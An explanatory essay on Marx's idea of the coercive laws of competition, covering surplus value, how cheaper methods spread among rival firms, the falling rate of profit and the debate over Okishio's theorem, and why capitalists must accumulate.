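# Marx on the coercive laws of competition and capitalists as personifications of capital

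## Capital, profit and competition in Marx's vocabulary

In the economic theory of Karl Marx (1818–1883), the coercive laws of competition are the pressures that rival firms put on one another to cut costs, adopt new methods and reinvest their profits. Marx held that an owner who resists these pressures eventually loses his market to owners who do not, so his personal wishes explain little of what his firm does. For the same reason, he described capitalists as "personifications" of capital, meaning that he considered them only in their economic role. The German political scientist Michael Heinrich (2012) writes in *An Introduction to the Three Volumes of Karl Marx's Capital* that a capitalist who tries to withdraw from constant accumulation and innovation faces bankruptcy, so relentless profit-seeking is a condition of staying in business rather than a moral failing. If that is right, replacing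 greedy owners with generous ones would change little as long as their firms still had to compete.

Marx built this argument from a small stock of terms, most of which he used in senses of his own.

### Selling in order to buy, and buying in order to sell

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx begins his account of capital with two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the proceeds. Marx writes this as C–M–C, in which a commodity is exchanged for money and the money for another commodity. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110, which gives the sequence M–C–M. The peasant's exchange makes sense even if the corn and the clothes are worth exactly the same, because he ends with a different kind of thing from the one he started with. The merchant starts and ends with money, and one sum of money differs from another only in size. If he expected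 to get back only £100, it would be safer to keep the money. Marx therefore writes the merchant's sequence as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. He calls the increment surplus value, and he calls money or goods that go through this movement capital. In this vocabulary, a loom becomes capital only when someone uses it to bring back more money than he laid out.

The peasant's exchange naturally ends when he has the clothes he wanted, since that want came from outside the market. The merchant ends with £110, which is a limited sum just as the £100 was, and he can trade with it again. If he spends it on himself it stops being capital, and if he locks it in a chest it earns nothing. If his aim was to enlarge the sum, he has the same reason to put the £110 into trade as he had with the £100, and so on without end. In the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks in which he worked out his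 theory in 1857–58, Marx borrowed an illustration from the Scottish clergyman Thomas Chalmers. A merchant worth £20,000 this year wants to be worth £24,000 next year, even if money has meanwhile lost so much value that the larger sum buys no more comforts than the smaller one did.

Marx writes only that the inducement to continue persists if someone has once made the expansion of value his aim. The formula M–C–M′ does not show that anyone must adopt this aim or keep it. An owner who makes his £10 and retires stops acting as a capitalist, but he makes no logical error. Marx needs something besides the formula to explain why owners in general continue, and much of the interest of his remarks on competition is in whether they provide that explanation.

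### Value, surplus value and the rate of profit

The cotton merchant may have gained his £10 simply by finding a seller who asked too little or a buyer who paid too much. Such gains cancel out across the market, and Marx wanted to explain how capitalists taken together can make a profit. His explanation rests on the labour theory of value, which holds that a commodity's value is the labour time socially necessary to produce it. This is the time it takes under average conditions in the trade, so a shoemaker does not make his boots more valuable by working slowly. It includes the labour already contained in the leather, wax and thread. One producer's own labour time (the individual value of his goods) can be above or below the average (their social value). A firm with a better method can therefore gain at the old price, and Marx later derived the pressure on its rivals from this gap between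 individual and social value.

In Marx's account, workers sell their labour power, their capacity to work for a given time. Its value is the labour time needed to produce what they live on. The employer can pay that value in full and still make a profit, because workers add more value in a day than it costs to support them for that day. Marx therefore divides the working day into necessary labour, which produces value equal to the wage, and surplus labour, which is unpaid. Surplus value is the value workers add beyond their wages, and Marx took it to be the source of all profit.

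In *Capital Vol. III* he supposes that 100 labourers earn £100 in wages for a week and spend half of each day replacing those wages. They add £200 of new value, of which £100 is surplus value. Marx calls the £100 paid in wages variable capital, since it comes back enlarged. Money spent on machinery and materials he calls constant capital, since on his theory it passes into the price of the product without growing. The rate of surplus value compares the surplus with wages alone:

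surplus value ÷ variable capital = £100 ÷ £100 = 100%.

The employer, however, wants a return on everything he has advanced. If he also used up £100 of machinery and materials, his rate of profit is

surplus value ÷ (constant capital + variable capital) = £100 ÷ £200 = 50%.

With £400 of machinery and materials, the rate of profit would be £100 ÷ £500, or 20%, though the workers had worked just as long for the same pay. *Capital Vol. III* points out that the rate of profit equals the rate of surplus value only when wages are the employer's only expense.

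Most economists reject the labour theory of value. They explain prices by supply and demand, in which labour is one cost among several and buyers' preferences matter as much as costs. One of the oldest objections to the theory follows from the figures just given. Two trades might have equal wage bills and equal surplus value, but one uses £100 of machinery and materials and the other £400. If goods sold at their values, the first trade would earn 50% and the second 20%. Investors would move their money towards the higher return until the rates evened out, and prices would then no longer match labour times. Marx saw the difficulty and promised to resolve it in a later volume. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *Zum Abschluss des Marxschen Systems* (1896), recalled that learned critics had confidently predicted he never could, while most of his followers were satisfied with the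 promise. Marx eventually answered that competition redistributes surplus value among the trades, so that goods sell at prices that include an average profit, while total profit still depends on total surplus labour. Few economists outside the Marxist tradition have accepted this answer. Only some steps in the argument about competition need the labour theory, and later sections identify them.

### The texts and their order

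Marx meant to write a systematic treatise on competition but never did, as the Italian economist Giulio Palermo observes in *Competition* (2017). Marx's discussions of the subject are scattered across works of very different standing, many of them unpublished when he died.

In his *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts* of 1844, Marx criticised economists for taking private property and competition for granted instead of explaining them. His collaborator Friedrich Engels had just traced competition to private property in his *Outlines of a Critique of Political Economy*. *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), a polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, continued Marx's criticism. Marx wrote the *Grundrisse* in 1857–58 and published a short book, *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, in 1859. Between August 1861 and July 1863 he filled another 23 notebooks,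 the second rough draft of *Capital*. Only fragments survive of the first book of the third draft, which he wrote in 1863–64. The first volume of *Capital* came out in 1867. In its preface Marx announced further books on the circulation of capital, the forms capital takes and the history of economic theory, but he finished none of them. Engels edited the second volume (1885) and the third (1894) from the manuscripts.

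The *Grundrisse* took far longer to reach readers. An institute in Moscow printed it in two parts in 1939 and 1941, and Palermo cites an estimate that only three or four copies reached the West. A 1953 German reprint made it widely available, and the English translation followed in 1973. Several generations of Marxists therefore argued about competition without having read Marx's most concise statement of what it is.

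In the *Grundrisse*, Marx planned six books. The first, on capital, was to begin with "capital in general", meaning what all capitals have in common, before turning to competition among "many capitals", the separately owned firms that confront one another in the market. He kept this order ten years later in the first volume of *Capital*. He writes in chapter 12 that a scientific analysis of competition is impossible until one understands the inner nature of capital, just as the apparent motions of the planets make sense only to someone who knows their real motions. Marx explains surplus value first because competition can at most divide it among firms, not produce it.

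Scholars disagree about how strictly Marx kept to the plan. Roman Rosdolsky, whose book on the *Grundrisse* shaped the modern debate, concluded that Marx gave up the category of capital in general because he found he could not describe capital without the relations between firms. Heinrich agrees that the category broke down, since it had to include everything that appears in competition while excluding competition itself. The American economist Fred Moseley replies that Marx dropped only the name and kept the distinction. Marx did not keep competition entirely out of the first volume, which officially sets the subject aside. Palermo counts twelve chapters in which the word "competition" appears.

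Marx's best-known sentences on the coercive laws of competition come from the first volume of *Capital*, where he says he is not yet analysing competition, so they anticipate his theory rather than present it in finished form. Heinrich warns more generally that anyone who stops after the first volume will get a distorted picture, because Marx completes its theory of value only at the end of the third.

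The German term has a shade of meaning that the English loses. The translation of chapter 12 uses "coercive laws of competition" for *Zwangsgesetze der Konkurrenz*, the phrase in the 1928 edition of *Der Produktionsprozeß des Kapitals*. *Zwang* means compulsion, and *Gesetz*, like the English "law", covers both an act of parliament and a regularity of nature. Marx also used the same compound in its legal sense. A heading in the German text of *Capital*, reprinted in Marx and Engels's *Werke*, applies it to the old statutes that lengthened the working day. The laws of competition are tendencies that nobody enacts, but an owner who disregards them suffers for it much as a lawbreaker does.

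### Does competition cause the drive to accumulate?

Accumulation is Marx's word for turning surplus value back into capital instead of consuming it. His fullest short statement of how competition bears on accumulation is a parenthesis in a discussion of overproduction in Notebook IV of the *Grundrisse*. He complains there that economists have understood competition only negatively, as the absence of guilds, monopolies and legal restrictions. (Palermo finds the same habit in present-day theory, where perfect competition means that no firm has any power over price.) Marx defines competition positively, as the inner nature of capital showing itself in the action of many capitals on one another, "the inner tendency as external necessity". Capital as such tends to expand beyond any given limit, including the quantity that the market can absorb. The individual owner experiences this tendency as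 external pressure from a rival who is expanding and who will take his customers if he does not expand too.

This formulation leaves unclear whether competition causes the tendency to expand or only enforces a tendency already present in capital. If owners expand because rivals would otherwise ruin them, competition looks like the cause.

Palermo holds that competition enforces the laws of capital but does not create them, and Marx's notebooks support him well. A little earlier in the *Grundrisse*, Marx imagines a worker who needs half a day to produce his own keep, so the employer gains the other half. The productivity of labour then doubles, and the worker's keep takes only a quarter of a day. The employer could now send him home after three quarters of a day and gain as much as before. Marx says the employer will still make him work the full day, because capital that stayed within a fixed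 limit would cease to be capital. This holds apart from competition, which Marx brings into the analysis later.

That last sentence is true by definition, however, so it does not explain what stops a contented employer from closing early. Palermo's reply that competition merely distributes profit that arises elsewhere does not help either, because it concerns the source of profit and does not explain why owners reinvest it when they could in principle consume it all. On reinvestment, Palermo himself gives competition a larger role, as the force that compels each capitalist to accumulate and as the internal engine of innovation. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel goes further, arguing in *The Laws of Motion of the Capitalist Mode of Production* that competition basically fuels accumulation. No capitalist can be sure of selling all that he has produced, so each tries to get ahead of the others.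 This takes more capital, which requires saving part of the surplus value.

The two views give different predictions for a firm without serious rivals. If competition causes accumulation, a secure monopolist should accumulate less, and may spend his profits on luxury or take more leisure. If competition only enforces a drive that capital already has, he should keep expanding for as long as he remains a capitalist. Marx would have objected to this test, because in the same parenthesis he insists that capital "can only exist as many capitals", and an economy with a single owner would no longer be capitalist in his sense. But particular firms are sometimes sheltered from competition for long periods, so it is still fair to ask how they behave.

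Mandel's answer seems to explain the individual owner's behaviour better. The threat of losing his business can explain why a man who would rather retire, or pay higher wages, keeps reinvesting, but M–C–M′ cannot. Competition compels expansion, however, only where producers depend on the market for their living and have to recover, with a profit, the money they have advanced. Two peasants who sell their spare corn at the same fair are competitors, but neither has to grow to survive, because both can live off their land if the corn does not sell. Marx had reason to put his analysis of capital first, since it describes the conditions under which competition forces producers to expand.

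## How one firm's cheaper method forces its rivals to copy it

In chapter 12 of the first volume of *Capital*, Marx interrupts his analysis of capital to show how competition works in a single trade. His sums are in old British money, in which a shilling (1s) is twelve pence (12d). In a twelve-hour day, a worker makes 12 articles, which sell for 1s each. The materials cost 6d an article, or 6s for the day. The worker's labour adds another 6s of value, from which the employer pays 5s in wages and keeps 1s as surplus value.

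One employer then finds a method that produces 24 articles in the same twelve hours. He spends 12s on materials but still only 5s on wages, so each article costs him 8½d, compared with 11d for his rivals. If he could sell all 24 at the old price, he would clear 7s a day. But Marx assumes that he can find buyers for twice as many articles only by charging less, say 10d. At that price he takes in 20s, spends 17s and keeps 3s, three times his earlier profit. In Marx's terms, the individual value of his articles has fallen to 9d (6d of materials and 3d of new labour), while their social value is still 1s because most of the trade still uses the old method. At 10d he undercuts his rivals and still sells each article for a penny more than its individual value.

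This extra profit lasts only until the others catch up. Marx writes that the law of value, which made the innovator sell below the old price, also "forces his competitors to adopt the new method". He does not work out what happens to a competitor who refuses, but the answer follows from his figures. At 10d, a firm using the old method takes in 10s for its 12 articles after spending 11s, so it loses 1s a day. If more firms switch and the price falls to 9d, it loses 2s a day. Once every firm has switched, each sells 24 articles at 9d for 18s, spends 17s and earns 1s again. With only two firms in the trade, the daily results would be:

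| | Firm B keeps the old method | Firm B adopts the new method |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the old method** | Price 12d: each earns 1s | Price 10d: A loses 1s, B earns 3s |
| **Firm A adopts the new method** | Price 10d: A earns 3s, B loses 1s | Price 9d: each earns 1s |

Each firm does better by switching, whatever the other does. A firm that switches earns 3s instead of 1s if its rival keeps the old method, and earns 1s instead of losing 1s if its rival switches too. Once his rival has switched, an owner who dislikes the new method, perhaps because of what it does to his workers, can keep the old one only as long as he can afford to lose a shilling a day.

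The table resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players has good reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off than if neither had made it. The difference is that both firms here end with the 1s they started with, and the lasting gain goes to customers, who pay 9d instead of 1s. It becomes a true prisoner's dilemma if the new method has a fixed cost that the price does not cover. Suppose each firm has to pay 6d a day to hire a machine. A lone innovator then earns 2s 6d, which is still better than 1s, but once both have switched, each earns only 6d. Neither can go back, because the old method would now lose it 1s a day. Any hire charge below 2s a day has the same effect.

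The table assumes that buyers will take 48 articles a day at 9d, up from 24 at 1s. If they don't, the firms cannot all return to their old profit, and some will have to lay off workers or close. The pressure on rivals to copy the innovator also depends on his price cut. Had he found buyers for all 24 of his articles at 1s, he would have made 7s, but his rivals would have earned as much as before and could have kept the old method. They start to lose money only when the price drops below 11d.

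### Who gains when everyone has switched

Capitalists as a class can still gain if workers buy the cheaper goods. The value of labour power falls with the value of what workers live on, so cheaper bread and shirts can reduce wages without lowering workers' standard of living. Marx supposes that the wage for a twelve-hour day falls from 5s to 3s. A worker then needs six hours instead of ten to replace it, and the surplus rises from 1s to 3s. Every employer now permanently earns what the innovator earned for a short time.

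A manufacturer who halves the labour needed to make his shirts wants the extra profit on them, and Marx remarks that he need not intend to lower wages. Shirts are a small part of what workers buy, so cheaper shirts lower wages only slightly, and his rivals benefit from this as much as he does. Wages could fall from 5s to 3s only if methods improved in many trades at once. In Marx's own example, doubling output lowers the price of the article by only a quarter, because the materials cost as much as before. Even if workers spent their entire wage on this article, the wage could fall only to 3s 9d.

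Employers also gain only if wages fall with prices. If workers keep their 5s wage, their standard of living rises and employers still get 1s. Marx excludes this case in chapter 12 by assuming that labour power sells at its value. Much of the later dispute about falling profits concerns that assumption.

### Machines that lose value before they wear out

The firms in the example change methods at no cost, but a firm that has bought machinery usually cannot. In chapter 15, Marx says that a machine wears out with use and rusts when idle, and that it can also lose value while it is as good as new. He calls this last loss moral depreciation, and it happens when a manufacturer makes the same machine more cheaply or brings out a better one. A machine's value depends on what it would cost to replace now, whatever its owner paid, so a rival's new equipment can reduce the value of the owner's capital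 as well as his daily profit.

Marx argues that the risk of a better machine appearing gives an owner a reason to lengthen the working day. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for 7½ years does as much work as one that runs 8 hours a day for 15 years, but the owner recovers its price in half the time. He then has less to lose if a better machine appears. This risk is greatest when a type of machine is new, because improvements come quickly then. Profits are also highest then, because few rivals have the machine yet. Owners therefore have the most reason to extend working hours when a labour-saving machine is new, even though one might expect it to shorten them.

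The same loss can also slow down copying. An owner who has already paid for his machines cannot get the money back by scrapping them, so he may keep them running as long as the price covers his wages and materials. A passage in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, which Engels worked up from Marx's notes, describes an owner who refuses to switch. His article costs 20s to make: 17s 6d for materials, 2s for wages and 6d for wear on the machinery. It sells for 22s. A new machine would halve the wages to 1s but treble the wear to 1s 6d, so the article would still cost him 20s. By Marx's measure it would contain less labour, and its value would fall from 22s to 21s. But the owner would save nothing, because part of the labour the machine saves is labour he never paid for, and he would have to throw away good machinery. Competition spreads methods that lower the owner's costs, which are not always those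 that save the most labour.

### What remains without the labour theory of value

Most of this argument depends only on prices and costs. An economist who rejects the labour theory can agree that a firm with lower costs can charge less, that a rival whose costs exceed the new price loses money and has to copy the method or leave the trade, and that copying brings the price down until the extra profit disappears. Moral depreciation doesn't depend on the labour theory either, since nobody will pay more for a used machine than for a new one that does the same work. And if wages fall along with the prices of the goods that workers buy, employers gain under any theory of value.

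Marx needs the labour theory to say exactly where the price settles. He puts it at 9d because each article then contains 6d of materials and half an hour of labour. On costs alone, any price above 8½d leaves some profit to a firm with the new method. Most economists would expect the price to settle where the firm earns as much on its capital as it could earn elsewhere. Marx also needs the theory to explain where the innovator's extra 2s comes from. He holds that exceptionally productive labour counts as intensified labour, so that twelve hours of it create 8s of value instead of 6s, and the worker replaces his wage in 7½ hours instead of ten. Without the theory, one can say simply that the innovator has lower costs than his rivals, who lose the same shilling a day under either explanation.

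### Marx's law of the falling rate of profit

The machine hired for 6d a day made both firms poorer because the product's price did not cover the cost of the machine. Marx would normally expect it to, since in his theory the wear on a machine passes into the value of the product. Each firm would then earn its 1s as before, but if it had to buy the machine, it would have more capital tied up in earning that shilling. Marx thought something like this happens across the economy, so that innovations that raise the innovator's profit eventually lower the rate of profit for everyone. In the *Grundrisse* he called this the most important law of modern political economy.

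In Marx's account, technical progress under capitalism mostly means that each worker handles more machinery and materials. Constant capital therefore grows in relation to wages, which Marx calls a rise in the organic composition of capital. Since only living labour adds surplus value in his theory, profit shrinks in relation to total capital. In his example of the 100 labourers, the rate of profit drops from 50% to 20% when machinery and materials grow from £100 to £400. Total profit can grow at the same time. In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx compares a capital of 6 million that yields 2 million with one of 18 million that yields 3 million. Profit has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 33⅓% to 16⅔%.

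Marx states in *Capital Vol. III Part III* that no capitalist voluntarily adopts a method that lowers his rate of profit, however productive it is. The innovator adopts it because it raises his rate at first, while his rivals' higher costs still keep the price up. His rivals then have to follow, the price comes down, and all of them are left with more machinery per worker and a lower rate of profit. Marx concludes that this fall in the rate is wholly independent of the capitalist's will. He adds that a lower general rate drives each owner to look for another temporary advantage, which starts the process again.

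Marx knew that rising productivity also has effects that work against the fall in the rate of profit. Machines and materials become cheaper, so their value grows more slowly than their quantity. The goods that workers buy also become cheaper, which raises the surplus value from each worker. He thought this second effect had a limit. Two workers who laboured twelve hours a day and lived on air would supply 24 hours of surplus labour, but 24 workers who each supplied two hours would give 48. He admitted that the rate of profit could even rise if machinery became much cheaper while surplus value per worker increased. But he insisted that it would fall in the long run, without showing that the forces pushing it down must be stronger.

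### Okishio's theorem

In *Technical changes and the rate of profit* (1961), the economist Nobuo Okishio challenged Marx's law of the falling rate of profit using Marx's own assumption about how owners choose their methods. He proved that if owners adopt only methods that lower their costs at current prices, and the real wage (the goods a wage buys) stays the same, the general rate of profit cannot be lower than before once the new method has spread and prices have settled.

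An economy that produces nothing but corn shows the idea. Under the old method, one unit of corn requires 0.5 units of seed and one unit of labour, and the wage is 0.3 corn for each unit of labour. The farmer advances 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 corn and harvests 1, so his rate of profit is

1 ÷ 0.8 − 1 = 25%.

A new method requires more seed, 0.6, but only half as much labour. The farmer's cost falls to 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75 corn, so he adopts the method. When every farmer has done so, the rate of profit is

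1 ÷ 0.75 − 1 = 33%.

This innovation fits Marx's description of progress, since it uses more constant capital and less labour, yet the rate of profit rises. The seed, the wages and the harvest all consist of corn, so a fall in the price of corn cannot eliminate the farmers' gain.

With many goods, prices shift against one another as a method spreads, and the result is less obvious. The American economist Samuel Bowles (1981), in *Technical change and the profit rate*, gives a short proof. He starts from the equation

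p = (1 + r)pM,

where p is the list of prices, r is the uniform rate of profit, and M records how much of every good, including the goods that workers consume, goes into a unit of each product. Take a new method that is cheaper than the old one at current prices. Now imagine a wasteful version of it, which uses just enough extra of one input to cost exactly as much as the old method. If a whole industry adopted the wasteful version, its costs would stay the same, so its price would too, and no other industry would notice any change. The general rate of profit would remain where it was. The real new method differs from the wasteful version only in using less of one input. By a theorem of the mathematician Georg Frobenius, a saving of this kind raises the rate of profit when the product enters, directly or indirectly, into the production of everything else. Improvements in a luxury good that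 no other industry uses leave the general rate unchanged.

Bowles's proof assumes that each industry makes a single product, that land is not scarce and that no machine lasts longer than one period. He adds that the result does not disprove a tendency for the rate of profit to fall, since real wages or other conditions may change.

The theorem exposes a gap in Marx's argument about workers who live on air. With no wages to pay, the old corn method would yield 100% and the new one 67%, so the highest possible rate of profit does fall. But at a wage of 0.3 corn, farmers will adopt a method only if its total cost is below 0.8 corn. Its seed must therefore cost less than 0.8, which keeps the highest possible rate above 25%. *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit* (Nakatani and Hagiwara 1997) repeats Okishio's complaint that Marx ignored the test of profitability for new methods. It seems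 fairer to say that Marx stated the test but did not follow it through to the prices that prevail after everyone has switched.

The result changes if the wage changes. In the corn economy, the new method raises the net product of a unit of labour from 0.5 to 0.8 corn. At the old wage of 0.3, workers' share of it drops from 60% to 37.5%, which in Marx's terms means that the rate of surplus value rises from 67% to 167%. Marx usually argued with the rate of surplus value held constant. To keep it at 67%, workers would have to receive 60% of the larger net product, or 0.48 corn. The farmer's cost would then be 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.48) = 0.84 corn, and his rate of profit would be

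1 ÷ 0.84 − 1 = 19%.

Any wage above 0.4 corn brings the rate of profit below the original 25%. So it can fall even while the rate of surplus value rises somewhat, as Marx said it could. But the new method is hard to blame for this fall. At a wage of 0.48, the old method would have cost 0.98 corn and yielded a profit of only 2%. Profits fell because wages rose by 60%, and the new method made up most of the loss.

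Li, Gu and Liang, in *The Empirical Relevance of the Okishio Theorem*, regard the theorem as little more than the common-sense point that lower costs make an economy more efficient. In their view, the struggle between employers and workers decides who benefits, and the theorem contradicts Marx only if he meant that the rate of profit must fall however high the rate of surplus value becomes. This reading preserves his law by making it depend on wages, but gives up his stronger claim that competition among owners is enough to lower the rate of profit for all of them. Rivals are still under pressure to copy a cheaper method, because a firm that keeps the old one loses money whether profits in general are rising or falling.

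### Replies to Okishio

The economist Anwar Shaikh disputed Okishio's account of how firms choose their methods. According to Li and colleagues, he held that a firm looks for the method with the lowest unit cost, and so the widest margin, because this lets it cut prices and take customers from its rivals. Such a method may need so much investment that the rate of profit falls even though the margin grows. Suppose an article sells for £10. The old method costs £8 and needs £10 of capital per article, so it yields a profit of £2, or 20% of the capital. The new method costs £7 but needs £20 of capital, so it yields £3, or 15%. The owner would reject the new method under Okishio's test but adopt it under Shaikh's, because he could then sell at £7.50, a price at which his rivals lose 50p on every article. The American economist Thomas Michl notes that Shaikh now calls this "real competition".

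Marx states flatly that no capitalist voluntarily lowers his rate of profit, which is evidence against Shaikh's reading. Yet in *Capital Vol. III* Marx also remarks that in a crisis a large capitalist may deliberately accept a lower rate to crowd out smaller ones. This could well be true of price wars, but it is less convincing as a general rule. An owner who can earn 20% in another trade gives up £1 a year for every £20 he puts into the new method. He can recover the loss only if he keeps his rivals out for some time, and in Marx's example they soon copy him. Shaikh's case is stronger for a firm that cannot easily leave its trade and expects a rival to move first. If every firm in the trade reasons this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

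Lyu (2025), in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit*, reaches a similar result by asking what owners count as a cost. Suppose the general rate of profit is 10% and a £100 machine, which lasts ten years, saves £15 a year in wages. Depreciation is £10 a year, so the machine lowers the owner's operating cost by £5 a year, and on Lyu's criterion he buys it. But £5 is a return of only 5% on the additional £100, and once all his competitors have bought the machine too, the general rate of profit falls. Earlier writers who extended Okishio's theorem to long-lived machinery counted the normal return on capital as a cost, and an owner who did the same would reject the machine.

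Lyu defends the narrower definition on the grounds that Okishio used it and that it matches Marx's "cost price", which excludes profit. It also agrees with accounting standards that separate operating costs from the cost of borrowing. The algebra holds, but the owner's behaviour is implausible. Accounting standards govern how firms report their costs, and a firm that follows them still has no reason to accept 5% when it could earn 10% elsewhere or would have to pay 10% on a loan.

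A third reply comes from the temporal single-system school, whose members read Marx as measuring a firm's capital by what the firm paid for its inputs. The American economist Andrew Kliman (2005), in *The Okishio Theorem*, objects that Okishio's rate of profit values inputs and outputs at the same prices. If productivity keeps rising and prices fall along with labour time, firms always pay more for their inputs than the same goods sell for later. In Kliman's example of two industries, wheat and iron, output and the use of iron grow by 10% each period while labour grows by 1.2%. Okishio's rate rises from 22% to 25%, while the rate on what firms actually paid falls from 22% to 15%. Kliman concedes that after a single innovation prices would settle and the actual rate would move to Okishio's. The British economist Alan Freeman (1998), in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, goes further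 and argues that with a constant real wage the rate must fall as long as capital accumulates in value terms.

The corn economy shows both the point and the weakness of this reply. A farmer who advances 0.75 corn and harvests 1 has a third more corn than he started with. If the price of corn falls by 8% between sowing and harvest, as it eventually does in each period of Kliman's example, his money grows by only 23%, less than the original 25%. Kliman is right that Okishio compares two settled states, and an economy with constant innovation may never reach the second. But the farmer can still buy a third more seed than he used last year. The lower figure matters to him if he has debts fixed in money, and to anyone who accepts labour time as the proper measure of wealth. Kliman thinks it fair to use Marx's measure, since Okishio's followers claim to have found a contradiction within Marx's own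 theory. Readers who do not accept the labour theory will see the fall from 33% to 23% as only a change in the price of corn.

### What has happened to profit rates

In *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, Basu, Huato and colleagues (2021) estimate that the world rate of profit fell from 14–15% in the early 1960s to about 12% in the early 1980s, recovered, and then drifted slightly downwards. They split the rate into output per unit of capital and the share of profits in output. Over the whole period the profit share rose by about 0.4% a year, but output per unit of capital fell by about 0.6% a year and pulled the rate of profit down. The estimates for the 1960s rest on only about 25 countries, most of them rich.

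Basu and his co-authors take these figures as support for Marx, who expected capital to grow faster than output and the rate of profit to fall even as workers' share shrank. The corn economy can produce the same pattern without violating Okishio's theorem. If the wage rises from 0.3 to 0.44 corn after the new method arrives, the profit share rises from 40% to 45% of the net product, output per unit of capital falls, and the rate of profit falls from 25% to 22%. Okishio's theorem applies only at a constant real wage, and in the United States the real wage more than doubled between 1947 and 2018. A long decline in the rate of profit is therefore consistent with both Marx's account and Okishio's.

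Li and colleagues tried to get around this difficulty with data on American nonfinancial corporations for the same years. They estimated how the rate of profit responds when firms use more capital relative to labour at a constant real wage. Profitability drops at first, which they attribute to the cost of installing machines and reorganising work, but after about two years the overall effect turns positive. Their main estimate is that 1% more capital relative to labour raises the rate of profit by 1.75% in the long run, for example from 5% to just under 5.1%. This favours Okishio, though not decisively. The estimate rests on 70 annual observations from one country. Capital per worker and wages rose together for most of that period, so separating their effects depends heavily on the statistical model. They also found no clear effect of wages on profits, although the theorem gives wages the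 central role.

The trend in more recent American figures depends on which businesses are included. In *Global profits*, the Marxist economist Michael Roberts (2026) finds that the overall rate of profit has declined modestly since the late 1990s. When he leaves out finance, insurance, real estate and government, the rate falls sharply through the 2010s and then rises after 2020. He attributes the recovery to a fall in labour's share of national income and rejects the investor Ruchir Sharma's view that government deficits account for more than half of corporate profits. If Roberts is right, profitability has recovered because wages have not kept pace with what workers produce, as Okishio's theorem would suggest.

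## Why a capitalist must expand to stay in business

An owner who has to copy his rivals' methods also has to pay for the new machines, usually out of his profits. In *Conversion of Surplus-Value into Capital*, chapter 24 of the first volume of *Capital*, Marx concludes that nobody can live indefinitely off a business that stays the same size. He begins with a master spinner who lays out £10,000, with £8,000 going on cotton and machinery and £2,000 on wages. The spinner makes £2,000 of surplus value in a year. If he spends it all on himself, the business stays the same size and makes another £2,000 the next year. If he instead spends it on materials and extra workers in the same proportions as before, it brings in an additional £400, and reinvesting that £400 brings in £80 more.

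Marx writes that the capitalist alone decides how to divide his surplus value between consumption and new capital, and calls the division "his deliberate act". But he goes on to argue that the capitalist has little choice. Misers and capitalists share a passion for wealth for its own sake, which Marx attributes to personal quirk in the miser and to a social mechanism in the capitalist, who is only one of its wheels. As capitalist production develops, a given kind of business needs more and more capital, and competition makes each capitalist feel this as an external law. He has to keep "constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it", and he can extend it only by accumulating.

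Marx argues that a capitalist must expand his capital to preserve it. An owner who starts the year with £10,000, makes £2,000 and spends £2,000 still has his £10,000, so Marx must mean that this sum will run a competitive spinning mill this year but may not in twenty years. Whether Marx is right depends on how much an owner loses by being smaller than his rivals.

### What a small firm loses

Marx gives his reasons briefly in chapter 25. Firms win customers by selling cheaply. How cheaply they can sell depends on how productive their workers are, and productivity depends on the scale of production, so large capitals beat small ones. The minimum capital needed to run a business under normal conditions also rises as industry develops. Owners who fall short of it crowd into trades that large-scale industry has only partly taken over. Competition is fiercest there because the firms are small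 and numerous, and it ruins many of their owners.

If unit costs fall steadily with size, every firm smaller than the largest is at some disadvantage. But if firms only have to reach a minimum size, one safely above it is at no disadvantage to a much bigger firm, and its owner needs to expand only as fast as the minimum rises.

Marx then distinguishes two ways capitals become larger. *Concentration* is the growth of individual capitals through accumulation. It is slow because all capitals together cannot grow faster than society's wealth, and because new firms keep splitting off from old ones, for example when heirs divide a family's property. *Centralisation* is the merging of existing capitals, either because a large firm takes over its rivals or because several owners form a joint-stock company. It can happen even if total wealth is not growing, and in a single trade it would reach its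 limit only when one firm owned all the capital in it. Competition drives centralisation, and so does credit, which gives capitalists who want to expand access to money from all over society.

Credit hurts small firms, but it also weakens a step in the argument of chapter 24, where Marx says that an owner can extend his capital only by accumulating. In chapter 25 he remarks that the world would still be without railways if it had had to wait for a few individuals to save enough to build one, and that joint-stock companies managed it almost at once. An owner might therefore spend his whole profit and expand with other people's money. Lenders, however, usually want a borrower to have his own money at stake. If a bank will lend £1 for every £1 the owner has put in, his firm can be twice as large as his savings, but it still cannot grow faster than they do. Selling shares removes this limit but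 leaves him with a smaller stake in the firm. The firm is still under the same pressure to grow, but its growth no longer depends on how much its founder saves.

### Motive, constraint and elimination

Even if size matters as much as Marx thought, competition could lead firms to reinvest through quite different mechanisms, which he does not separate. It might give owners a motive, because an owner who expands can take his rivals' customers. This motive works on people who want more money, and Marx thinks that avarice is a ruling passion in the early days of capitalism and that every upstart goes through the same stage. But it cannot explain why an owner who is content with his income should expand.

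The contented owner may still expand because he sees that he will otherwise lose his business, like the manufacturer who loses a shilling a day by keeping the old method. Competition then limits his choices. He need not be greedy, but he has to want to stay in business and notice the danger in time. Marx describes this case when he writes that an owner must extend his capital in order to preserve it.

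Competition can also eliminate firms whose owners choose not to expand. The remaining firms will then be ones that expanded, whatever their owners wanted or understood. The American economist Armen Alchian (1950) analysed this possibility in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, without mentioning Marx. He wanted to show that economists can predict how an industry will behave even if businessmen have no idea how to maximise their profits. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict that before long everyone still travelling will be on it. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic that remains will be on that road instead, even though no driver has changed his route.

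Alchian expected businessmen to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, often without knowing why it works, rather than act at random. He compared this imitation to heredity in biology. An owner might reinvest his profits simply because successful firms do.

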